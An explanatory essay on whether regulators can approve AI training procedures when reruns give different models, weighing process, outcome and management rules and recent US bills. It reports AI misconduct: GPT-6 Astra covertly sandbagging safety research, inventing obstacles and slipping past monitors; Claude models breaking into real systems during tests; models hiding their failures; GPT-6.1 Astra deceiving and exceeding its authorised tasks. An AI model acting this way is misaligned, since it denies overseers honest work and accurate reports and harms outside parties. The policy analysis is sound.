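# Can Regulators Specify Training Procedures When Outcomes Vary Between Runs?

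## Training runs, and three kinds of rule a regulator can write

A government that wants AI models to be safe can write rules about how developers train them, how the finished models perform, or how developers manage their own risks. Rules on training look attractive because they apply before anyone uses the model, and because regulators in other industries already approve methods of manufacture. But training involves chance, so a developer who trains a model twice by the same procedure can get two models that behave differently.

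Suppose a regulator approves a training procedure and the developer runs it twice. When the first model fails at a task, it admits this in its answer. The second model fails just as often but presents its wrong answers as correct. It is then unclear whether the approval meant anything. Real training runs have varied in a similar way. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times using one procedure, and the resulting versions admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures.

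The approval was correct if the regulator only wanted to certify that the developer took certain steps, because the developer took them both times. If it was meant to predict that models trained this way will admit failure, it was wrong in one case out of two, and two cases are far too few to show how often it would be wrong in general. The approval did not protect users of the second model.

### From random numbers to a finished model

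A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, often many billions. These are the weights. The function takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and training is the search for weights that make those probabilities useful. The developer starts from random weights, feeds in a small batch of text and measures how badly the model predicted each next token. That measure is the loss. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. The training program moves each weight a little the other way and goes on to the next batch. In symbols, one step is

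w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(w(t), B(t))

where w(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, B(t) for the batch, g for the gradient and η for a step size that the developer chooses. Working systems add refinements to this formula but keep its general shape.

A training run is one execution of the whole training sequence, from the starting weights to the weights the developer keeps. The training procedure is everything the developer fixes for a run: the data, the code, settings such as η, the stages and their order, and any checks.

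Most of the computing traditionally goes into pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict a huge and varied body of text. A pre-trained model can continue almost any document, but it is an unreliable assistant because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. The later stages, called post-training, shape the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues next-token prediction on examples of the responses it wants. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score covers only what the developer thought to include. Feng and colleagues point out that if a checker looks at whether the final answer to a sum is right, the reward does not determine how the model should talk about the sums it gets wrong.

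### Where chance enters

The first random input to a training run is w(0), the initial weights. If developers set them all to the same value, weights in matching positions would receive identical gradients and stay identical throughout training, and the model would waste most of its capacity. Developers therefore set them with a random number generator. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers each time.

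The program also shuffles the training text, so the batches B(1), B(2) and so on differ between runs even when the text as a whole is the same. Different early batches change the weights in different ways, so later batches act on different weights and the runs diverge.

Initial weights and data order alone can matter a good deal. *Through the Looking Glass*, a 2026 paper on reading the internal workings of language models, gives a small example from pre-training, in which eight runs of an ordinary procedure differed only in these two respects. Five finished with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three finished at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. A developer would notice runs as poor as these three on its own quality measures and discard them. Variation in a behaviour that nobody measures is harder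 to deal with, because the developer has no reason to discard the run.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness, sampled outputs. The model produces an answer one token at a time, and if it gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, the program chooses between them at random with those probabilities. The sampled answers are then used for the next update, so chance affects what text the model learns from, whereas in pre-training it only affects the order of a fixed body of text. An answer that happens to be sampled and scores well becomes more probable, so it is sampled more often and reinforced further. A behaviour can also disappear from the samples altogether, and then no reward can bring it back because there are no instances of it to reward.

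The last source is the order of arithmetic, and it surprises people who assume that a computer with a fixed seed must always give the same result. Computers store these numbers with a limited count of digits. Double precision, a standard 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones, and around 10^16 it can represent only even whole numbers. Take three numbers: 10^16, −10^16 and 1. Added from the left,

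(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1.

With the brackets moved,

10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) = 10^16 − 10^16 = 0.

The inner sum in the second line should be −9,999,999,999,999,999. The computer can't represent that odd number exactly, so it rounds it to −10^16 and the 1 is lost. Goldberg (1991) gave the same example with 10^30 in place of 10^16, to show why a programming language has to respect brackets. Training often uses shorter formats, where this happens with much smaller numbers. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 gives 256.

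A gradient is a sum over many examples, and a large run spreads that sum over many chips. The order in which the partial sums are added depends on how the software splits the batch, on the model of chip, and sometimes on which chip finishes first. Two mathematically equivalent orders give totals that differ in the last digits. The difference is usually tiny, but it carries into later steps. In reinforcement learning, a very small shift in a probability can change one sampled token, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

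Two runs of "the same procedure" can still differ in details that few people drafting a rule about training would think to mention, such as the version of a hardware driver. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what jointly determines a trained model: the code, the data, the settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software from the training framework down to the compiler, and the hardware down to the chip design, the driver and the way the chips are connected. The random numbers can depend on how work is scheduled across machines as well as on the seed.

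### Two meanings of "reproducible"

Engineers and regulators both like to ask whether training is reproducible, and the word covers two different properties.

A replay repeats a recorded run with the same seed, software and order of arithmetic, and succeeds if it ends in the same weights bit for bit. Hatta has this property in mind, borrowing it from "reproducible builds", in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets an identical program file. A rerun executes the same procedure with fresh random choices or a different order of arithmetic. The weights will differ, so a rerun succeeds if the resulting model behaves in much the same way. The Open Source AI Definition, a 2024 standard for what may be called open-source AI, is closer to this second property because, by Hatta's account, it requires enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially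 equivalent" system. Its critics object that this falls short of real reproducibility.

Neither property implies the other. Exact replay shows that nothing uncontrolled entered the computation, but new runs of the same procedure can still give very different results. If someone writes down every roll of a die, anyone can repeat the sequence from the notes, but the next real roll is as uncertain as before. Feng and colleagues got identical results in all five of their exact replays, using the same kind of training whose reruns varied so widely. Conversely, the five good runs in *Through the Looking Glass* started from different weights and read their data in different orders, yet ended at nearly the same quality. A procedure can be that consistent even on machines that cannot replay a single run exactly.

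A regulator can also use replay to check how an existing model was trained. If an inspector repeats the recorded run and gets the weights the developer is selling, then the declared procedure did produce this model. Engineers have made real progress towards doing this in practice. Reruns give evidence of what the procedure is likely to produce next time, or when another developer uses it.

A regulator could write the seed, software versions and hardware into the approved procedure so that it can have only one result. The regulator would then in effect be approving a single model, and would have to examine that model to learn whether it is acceptable. The approval would also lapse whenever the developer added data, corrected a bug or bought newer chips, because each change leads to a training run whose result nobody has seen.

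### Process rules, outcome rules and management rules

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort the rules a legislator can choose from by the stage of a firm's activity they target. A firm plans, then acts, and its actions produce outputs, some of which matter to the public.

A process rule intervenes at the acting stage. It names a technology the firm must use or a step it must follow. Coglianese and Lazer call such rules technology-based, and others call them prescriptive. In *Coglianese NAS Regulatory Design Presentation*, Coglianese gives the example of an order to install a hazard warning sign in a certain colour scheme. An inspector needs only to look at the sign, because the regulator had to settle whether it prevents accidents when writing the rule. For AI, a process rule would govern how a model is trained. The European Union's AI Act has something like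 a process rule in its article on training data, which sets a standard for the "statistical properties" of the data behind certain systems, as Coglianese and Crum note in *Leashes, not guardrails*.

An outcome rule, or performance-based rule, applies to outputs. For example, the law may cap workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical and let the employer choose between better ventilation, a sealed process and a different chemical. Firms can look for the cheapest method that works, but somebody has to be able to measure the result. Coglianese and Crum imagine a rule requiring a chatbot to respond with information about a crisis line when asked for instructions on self-harm. As a rule about training, this is an outcome rule, because it fixes what the finished model must do and lets the developer decide how to achieve it. Coglianese and Crum class it as prescriptive regulation, and it does prescribe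 a particular response.

A management rule regulates planning. The standard example is food safety. Inspectors in American meat plants used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require a system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Each plant must identify its own hazards, find the points where it can control them, set its own limit for each point, check that it stays within those limits, correct any problems and keep records. Inspectors review the plan and the records, and may also take samples. Coglianese and Crum propose the same approach for AI developers, who would document what a system is for, search for ways it could fail (for example by deliberately attacking it, known as red-teaming), act on what they find, and repeat the process.

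The word "process" can mislead in this literature. Coglianese and Lazer warn that other scholars call management rules "process-based", and *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) lists "process-oriented" as another name for them. A duty to write a risk plan and a duty to train in a particular way are very different burdens, so it matters which one an author means. The differences between the three kinds of rule are also a matter of degree. A Mercatus Center paper repeats a saying from the US Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe". Each added detail about how to be safe makes such a rule more prescriptive. One law can also combine all three kinds.

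A process rule requires the regulator to assume more than the other two kinds do. The regulator has to believe that the required step leads to the result reliably enough that checking the step can replace checking the result. A warning sign, for example, is the same whoever installs it. Coglianese and Crum doubt that AI offers this kind of stability, partly because changes made during training can cause "wild fluctuations in model outcomes". They are referring to developers who configure training differently from one another. Run-to-run variation is a harder problem for a process rule, because the result can change even when the developer has changed nothing that the rule mentions.

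### What a clean record proves

A regulator who approves a procedure on evidence, or a model on tests, usually relies on a record of trials without failures. If the trials are independent and have the same chance of failure, the regulator can calculate exactly how strong that evidence is.

Call the true failure rate p. A single trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Now find the rate at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty event:

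(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper limit on p, or the zero-failure bound. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

With n = 20, 0.05^(1/20) is about 0.861 and the bound is about 14%, so twenty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of one in seven. With n = 300 the bound is about 1%. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged this "rule of three" on surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no major vascular injury that cost a limb or a life. Depending on the series, the published records were compatible with from 4 such injuries per 1,000 operations to 12 per 100.

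The formula can also be used to plan how many trials to run. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, replace 0.05 with any error level α and solve for the number of trials, n = ln α / ln(1 − p). Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

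The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such a limit in later calculations, in the hope of being cautious, can lead to worse decisions. They prefer to combine the record with whatever else is known about the risk. That is sound advice where much is known, as with a small change to a familiar operation, but with a new training procedure there may be little other knowledge to add to the record.

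The bound depends on what counts as one trial. If a tester gives one model 300 independent prompts and sees no failure, the 1% bound applies to that model on prompts of that kind. If the tester is assessing the training procedure instead, each trial is a training run, which might count as a failure if, for example, the model it produces hides more than half of its mistakes. The 300 prompts then amount to one trial, and with n = 1 the bound on the procedure's failure rate is 95%.

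## The case for rules on how models are trained

Supporters of rules on training point first to harms that testing the finished model would catch too late or miss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer is willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. He argues that the people who build AI can change the odds of disaster, and so rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. This view is reasonably consistent with variation between runs, since the training procedure sets the odds of a bad outcome even though individual runs turn out differently.

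Testing a model for some harms can cause those harms. If a regulator tests whether a model would break into outside computers, a simulated internet shows only how it behaves in the simulation, while a test on the real internet risks an actual break-in. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman from California, was referring to incidents of this kind when she complained in a statement that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

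Other harms would appear only outside tests, because something about the test changes how the model behaves. The zero-failure bound doesn't apply to these harms, because it covers only the conditions the test sampled.

Rules on training also take effect earlier than rules on release. A finished model is a file that a thief can copy, and the developer can use it inside the company long before any public release, including to help build the next model. A rule that applies at release covers neither the theft nor the internal use. A rule on training binds the developer from the first step, before it has spent the money and while changing its plans is still cheap.

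These are good reasons for wanting to act early, but they do not show that any particular training rule works. The argument from untestable harms also makes such rules hard to justify, because showing that a training step prevents a harm normally requires measuring the harm with and without the step, and the argument's premise is that this cannot be done safely. This problem is easiest to avoid when the link between the step and the harm is obvious without a test. For example, a model whose training data contained no detailed instructions for growing dangerous pathogens will probably be less useful to someone who wants to grow them. No known step has an equally obvious link to a model's honesty when nobody is checking.

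### Judging a procedure by everything it might produce

Variation between runs gives people who want to regulate training one of their better arguments, even though it also looks like a problem for them. Legal writing about machine learning tends to focus on whether a particular decision was wrong, or how often a particular model errs. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, argue that both questions come too late, because the same code could have produced many other models. They want the law to consider the distribution of possible outcomes as well.

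The main illustration is a hypothetical lender whose engineers write code to train models that predict credit scores. They run the code many times on different subsets of the data, and each run produces a different model, so each applicant gets a range of scores. Suppose two applicants' ranges overlap, and some models score one clearly above the other while others score them about the same. Nobody can say which models are right, because there is no true credit score to compare them with. Once the lender picks one model, each applicant's score is fixed and the usual legal questions can begin. By then, the choice of model has already decided the outcome for some applicants without anyone examining that choice.

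Creel and Hellman wrote that an algorithm produces the same result whenever it runs on the same inputs, and that even an algorithm with some randomness is reproducible at a higher level of abstraction. Cooper and colleagues reply that this is true of a trained model but not of the procedure that trained it. They cite an experiment in which Qian and others repeatedly trained models with the same procedure, data and software seed. Measures of fairness between groups still varied by up to 12.6%. In some cases, one model met a US legal threshold for fairness on the test data and another violated it. A regulator who happened to test the model that met the threshold would have approved it, but would have learned little about what the next run would produce.

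The question that Cooper and colleagues want asked is whether a training process is "robust enough to justify the use of any such model". A small calculation shows what this adds. Suppose procedure A gives models whose safety scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, procedure B gives an average of 65 with a standard deviation of 2, and a score below 60 is unacceptable. Suppose also that the scores follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve. The failure rates are then

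A: P(score < 60) = Φ((60 − 70)/10) = Φ(−1) ≈ 16%

B: P(score < 60) = Φ((60 − 65)/2) = Φ(−2.5) ≈ 0.6%

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. B is far safer as a procedure. But a regulator who saw one model from each would find A's model the better of the two about 69% of the time, since the difference between the scores averages 5 with a standard deviation of √(10² + 2²) ≈ 10.2, and Φ(5/10.2) ≈ 0.69. Testing single models can therefore favour the more dangerous procedure, and only reruns would reveal the mistake.

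Cooper and colleagues offer the distributional view as a complement to judging individual outcomes. They do not propose that governments license training procedures, and parts of their paper complicate the case for approving one. They call randomness "stochastic" only if it follows the laws of probability, as the random draw of training data does. Differences that come from hardware and from choices the software makes while running are, in their terms, non-deterministic but not stochastic, and they warn that conclusions drawn from probability theory may not hold there. If a new driver shifts the results, earlier reruns are weaker evidence about later ones, and the assumption behind the zero-failure bound, that every trial has the same chance of failure, no longer holds. A regulator could partly address this by asking for reruns on different machines and software versions, but these would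 give evidence only about the variation it thought to include.

The "lawlessness" in the title refers to an old idea in internet law, that "code is law" because software regulates what people can do. The idea assumes that code applies fixed if/then rules. Cooper and colleagues conclude that machine learning code evades this sort of regulation because it doesn't apply such rules. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects the same variation in outcomes with legal arbitrariness and the right to due process. The argument by Cooper and colleagues gives regulators a reason to examine training procedures, but also to doubt that approving the code settles how the model will behave.

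### Four strengths of process rule

Rules on training can specify anything from a single number to a full set of instructions. Variation between runs badly undermines some of these rules and hardly affects others, depending on what they demand.

The weakest rule on training is a cap on inputs. A law might forbid any run above a certain amount of compute, or limit how many chips a developer may use for training. Developers can know before starting a run that they will comply, because compliance doesn't depend on what the run produces. Variation between runs matters only to the reason for the cap. If the regulator chose the number because smaller models lack some dangerous ability, and reruns at the same compute differ in that ability, a few models under the cap may have it anyway. The regulator can lower the cap to leave a margin. But a cap doesn't restrict how the models below it behave.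 Feng and colleagues' 20 small models would all have complied, even though some were less honest than others.

A rule can also forbid a step, such as rewarding a model for hiding its reasoning from a monitor or letting an AI system change the training code without a person's approval. The developer complies by not taking the step, so an unlucky run cannot turn compliance into a breach. The ban blocks only one way a harm can arise. Variation between runs does make it harder to gather evidence for the ban. With a spread like the one Feng and colleagues found, one run with the suspect step and one without could differ by more than 60 percentage points even if the step had no effect. Showing that a step is harmful therefore requires several runs of each kind.

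The case for requiring a step depends more on what the step does. If the law requires a developer to stop halfway through training and test the model, the test gives information about that run whether or not the run is going well. The same holds for keeping records or having a person sign off on each stage. But a step meant to improve the model, such as an extra stage of training that rewards it for admitting failure, can work in one run and do little in the next. Suppose the step raises the average score by one standard deviation of the run-to-run spread, which is a large effect in most fields. If scores are normally distributed, a run with the step beats a run without it with probability Φ(1/√2) ≈ 76%, so in roughly one comparison out of four, the developer who skipped the step has the better model.

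The most detailed kind of rule is a complete recipe, which fixes the data, the code, the settings and the order of the stages. Variation between runs undermines this kind of rule the most, because a government has no reason to impose hundreds of technical choices on a developer unless together they reliably produce an acceptable model. If one run in ten goes wrong, the public can still get a bad model when the developer has followed every instruction. Drug regulators do approve recipes, but they ask for evidence that the process gives consistent batches.

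The randomness of training is a serious objection to rules that prescribe a recipe, or that require any step whose value lies in how it changes the model. It has little force against a cap or a ban, where the case depends on whether the number or the forbidden step is well chosen.

### What the SAFE AI Act draft would regulate

The most ambitious American attempt at rules of this kind is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Its sponsors are Jacobs, Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah). They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December, the date on Beyer's press release as carried by Targeted News Service. Sponsors use a discussion draft to gather comments before introducing a bill, so the wording may change.

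Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the bill the first to deal directly with the pace of AI development and with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The bill would give the main power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. CAISI could require developers of frontier (the most advanced) models to set and keep to bounds on how fast the models' capabilities grow or on what goes into building them. It could also require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues interpret these two powers together as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

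The draft includes bounds on inputs and bounds on the growth of capabilities, which work very differently. A developer can plan to stay under a cap on inputs, but nobody knows for certain in advance what capabilities a run will produce. Suppose each new model could score at most ten points above the last one on some agreed test. A developer could aim for a gain of eight and get twelve, and another run of the same procedure might have given nine. The only way to be sure of complying is to test the model at intervals during training and stop when it reaches the limit. In the terms used here, that makes the bound an outcome rule applied before training ends. It can still work, but it needs a reliable test and must require repeated measurements.

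A requirement for human oversight is also a ban on proceeding without it. The requirement applies however a run turns out, but it depends on definitions. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, written a month before the SAFE draft appeared, Lorica (2026) asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica, who describes himself as cautious about new regulation and would rather apply existing laws sector by sector, is not sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition. The SAFE draft partly avoids this problem, because its duty to keep people involved applies whether or not an activity counts as self-improvement. But the duty still depends on the definition of "meaningful", and CAISI would have to say whether a person who approves a thousand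 changes a day without reading them is involved enough.

The draft combines training rules with testing. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they were deployed, whether internally or externally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues describe no complete training recipe in the draft. As they report it, the draft sets caps and required steps for development and uses tests to judge the finished model, which is roughly the division that makes sense when outcomes vary between runs.

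The timetable is its weak point. The power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait" given the speed of AI progress.

### Two regulators that already look at learning

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have had to deal with learned software for some years. Most of these models are narrower than language models, but the legal problem is similar.

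A maker of medical devices in the United States normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits hardware better than software that improves whenever its maker retrains it on new scans. In 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and the agency finalised guidance on such plans for AI software in 2024. The plan describes the maker's intended changes, assesses their benefits and risks, and includes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, and testing and releasing the new version. The maker sets the acceptance criteria in advance, and under the plan it can release a retrained version without another submission only if that version meets them.

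The FDA is thus approving a training method before anyone has seen the models it will produce. It can do this because every new version has to pass the test. If a run turns out badly, the maker loses time and patients keep the old version. However, a maker might retrain until something passes. If a poor model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, ten independent attempts give a 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% chance that at least one will. A careful protocol has to limit the attempts, or count them and use fresh test data. The narrow job of a device also makes this approach easier. A maker can write down in advance how often software must spot a bleed on a brain scan, but it is much harder to write acceptance criteria for everything a general-purpose model might do.

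The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to addressing run-to-run variation. Engineers usually show that aircraft software is safe by tracing each piece of code back to a requirement. They cannot trace a model's weights this way, so EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) sets out "learning assurance", a chain of evidence that runs from the data through the training process to the trained model and then to the version installed in the aircraft. One objective asks the applicant to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm. The guidance says that changes in the training data, random initial weights, the optimisation method and the choice of settings can cause instability, and that controlling them helps show that the learning process is repeatable. A separate objective covers whether the trained model remains stable when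 its inputs change slightly.

This is a limited precedent for requiring developers to show how much results vary between reruns. The paper is guidance and sets no general limit on how far results may differ. It covers models that stop learning before approval and leaves reinforcement learning, which shapes much of a language model's behaviour, for later work. EASA still requires tests of the trained model, and neither agency has approved a training method and then accepted the resulting model without checking it.

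### If nobody knows which step to regulate

A critic can accept all of this and still object that a regulator needs some idea of which training steps matter before forbidding or requiring any, and that even developers often don't know.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) is good evidence for the critic. Staff had noticed that the company's model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without admitting it, abandoning solutions that were working and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then tested it on matched coding tasks, worded either as safety research or as research into making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The company's monitors mostly failed to detect the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement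 learning and was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

If the company that designed the training, ran it and held all the records could not identify the responsible step, an outside agency writing rules a year in advance could not have known to ban it. Run-to-run variation makes the search harder. To show that a step caused the gap, a developer would have to train several times with the step and several times without it, and each frontier-scale run is very expensive. The objection therefore succeeds against a rule that forbids a specific cause of covert underperformance.

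This is less of a problem for a rule that requires measurement. OpenAI could tell that the gap grew during reinforcement learning because it could compare the model at different points in training. A regulator could require developers to run matched comparisons like this one at set intervals, keep the intermediate versions of the model, and stop to investigate if a gap passes a certain size. Nobody would need to know the cause beforehand. The rule would also apply to the run that actually happened, whether it was lucky or unlucky. Its weakness is that someone must first think of the right comparison. In this case, people built the test only after noticing odd behaviour. Required measurements are good at catching the return of a known problem but much worse at finding a new one.

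Caps on compute or on the speed of development need even less theory. They rest on the broad belief that larger or faster steps leave less time to notice what has gone wrong, and don't require any account of how bad behaviour arises. Many people reject that belief or think it doesn't justify the delay, but their disagreement is about policy, and better knowledge of reinforcement learning would not settle it.

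The last objection is that training methods change faster than law. A rule drafted around pre-training would have barely covered the stage where OpenAI saw the gap grow. The behaviour was also essentially absent in OpenAI's earlier model and clear in the later one, which suggests that a regulator cannot assume that what held for one generation holds for the next. A complete recipe is affected most, because it goes out of date with every improvement and, while in force, can oblige developers to use a method they know is worse. Bans also go out of date, because a developer can often find a new technique that has the same effect but does not fit the old description.

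Sponsors of the SAFE AI Act say they designed the bill to adapt as the technology changes. One way to do that is to let CAISI set bounds instead of writing the numbers into the statute. Another is to follow the model of the FDA's plans, in which the developer proposes the changes it expects to make and the regulator approves the method and the acceptance criteria together. This keeps the rule closer to current practice, because the people who know the technique write the first draft. It also gives the developer considerable influence over the standard it must meet, and a regulator with few engineers may find it hard to challenge the developer's proposal.

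## The case for testing each finished model

A regulator can avoid most of the difficulties of judging a training procedure by judging the finished model instead. People use that one model and never encounter the others that the same procedure might have produced. A worse model from a rerun would matter only if the developer released it, and then it would have to pass the tests too.

Feng and colleagues trained 20 small models that differed widely in how often they admitted failure. After any one run, a tester can collect 400 of that model's failures and count how many it admitted. If the true rate is 80%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. With this modest test, the tester can easily distinguish a model that admits 80% of its failures from one that admits 26%, even though nobody could have predicted which of the two the procedure would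 produce.

Models are also easier to test than most manufactured goods, because testing doesn't wear them out and copies of a model are identical files. A result for one copy holds for every other copy, as long as the developer runs them with the same instructions and tools. By contrast, a factory builds every aircraft separately, so the Federal Aviation Administration approves the maker's production system as well as the design.

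An outcome rule can stay in force when training methods change. A rule that a model must not help people make biological weapons means the same thing whether the developer uses pre-training, reinforcement learning or a technique nobody has invented yet. Testers have to update their tests as models gain abilities, but they can do so without knowing how the developer produced those abilities.

Developers also remain free to look for better procedures, and they have a financial reason to do so. Suppose each training run costs C and produces an acceptable model with probability q. An acceptable model then costs C/q on average, so raising q from 50% to 90% cuts the average cost from 2C to about 1.1C. The regulator doesn't need to understand how the developer improved the procedure. This assumes that the test rarely passes a bad model by luck, and the chance of that happening at least once grows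 with every extra attempt.

### Who would test, and who could block a release

Amodei, the head of a leading developer, proposes a law along these lines in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He compares advanced models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants a regulator modelled on the FAA. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or deter deployment if it found, in light of the tests, that the model presented "unacceptable risks" in those areas. The essay doesn't define "unacceptable" numerically, so much would depend on how officials interpreted it. Partly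 for that reason, Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism.

Amodei also explains in the essay why Anthropic did not ask for this sooner. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their tests and safety procedures. Writing an outcome rule requires less knowledge of training than writing a process rule, but it still requires knowing which outcomes to test for.

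By November, Amodei was asking for more than a test at release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could also block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it governs. Testing requirements can have that effect because a large developer can absorb the cost and delay more easily than a small one.

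Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in a press release on 3 December 2026, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require approval before a model is released. Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and argued that only a law could bind every company. Monitors inside a company would see far more than an agency that receives a finished model a few weeks before launch. How strict an approval rule is in practice depends on who does the testing and what counts as a pass.

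If the evaluator does nothing, an approval rule keeps the model unreleased, while a power to block lets the developer release it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a third arrangement, in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but cannot block the release, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. The paper points out that this safeguard depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. Under an approval rule, an agency with too few engineers will instead either hold up safe models or approve models it has barely examined.

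The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, works differently from a release test. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the July version defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification. The heaviest duties fall on the developers that spend the most. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, explains that private organisations with a government licence would judge whether a developer's framework, if followed properly, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. In the terms used here, that is closer to a management rule than an outcome rule, because these organisations would assess the developer's plan and would not have to pass or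 fail each model.

The July bill does include ways to compel developers to act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and an emergency authority for the government. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" but with "a big stick attached". The sponsors have since revised the bill. Trahan published a summary of the new version on 19 November, with the full text still to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

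President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary reviews in which federal agencies assess new frontier models for national security risks, Roll Call reported. Mills (2026) adds in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment. In late October, a task force under Jay Clayton was still working out the government's relationship with developers, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

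The government can still restrict a particular model by other means. Mills reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safety guardrails. If so, officials responded to a defect in finished models without any rule on how the company had trained them. But export law is a limited substitute for a release test, because it controls who may receive a model abroad and doesn't restrict its use at home.

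Several members of Congress want stronger federal powers over AI. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require the Energy Department to test models before developers could market them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A Senate draft of September 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, while overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). The SAFE AI Act draft would combine a power to block releases with rules on training.

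### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model after testing it, as these bills would have a government do. The company had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

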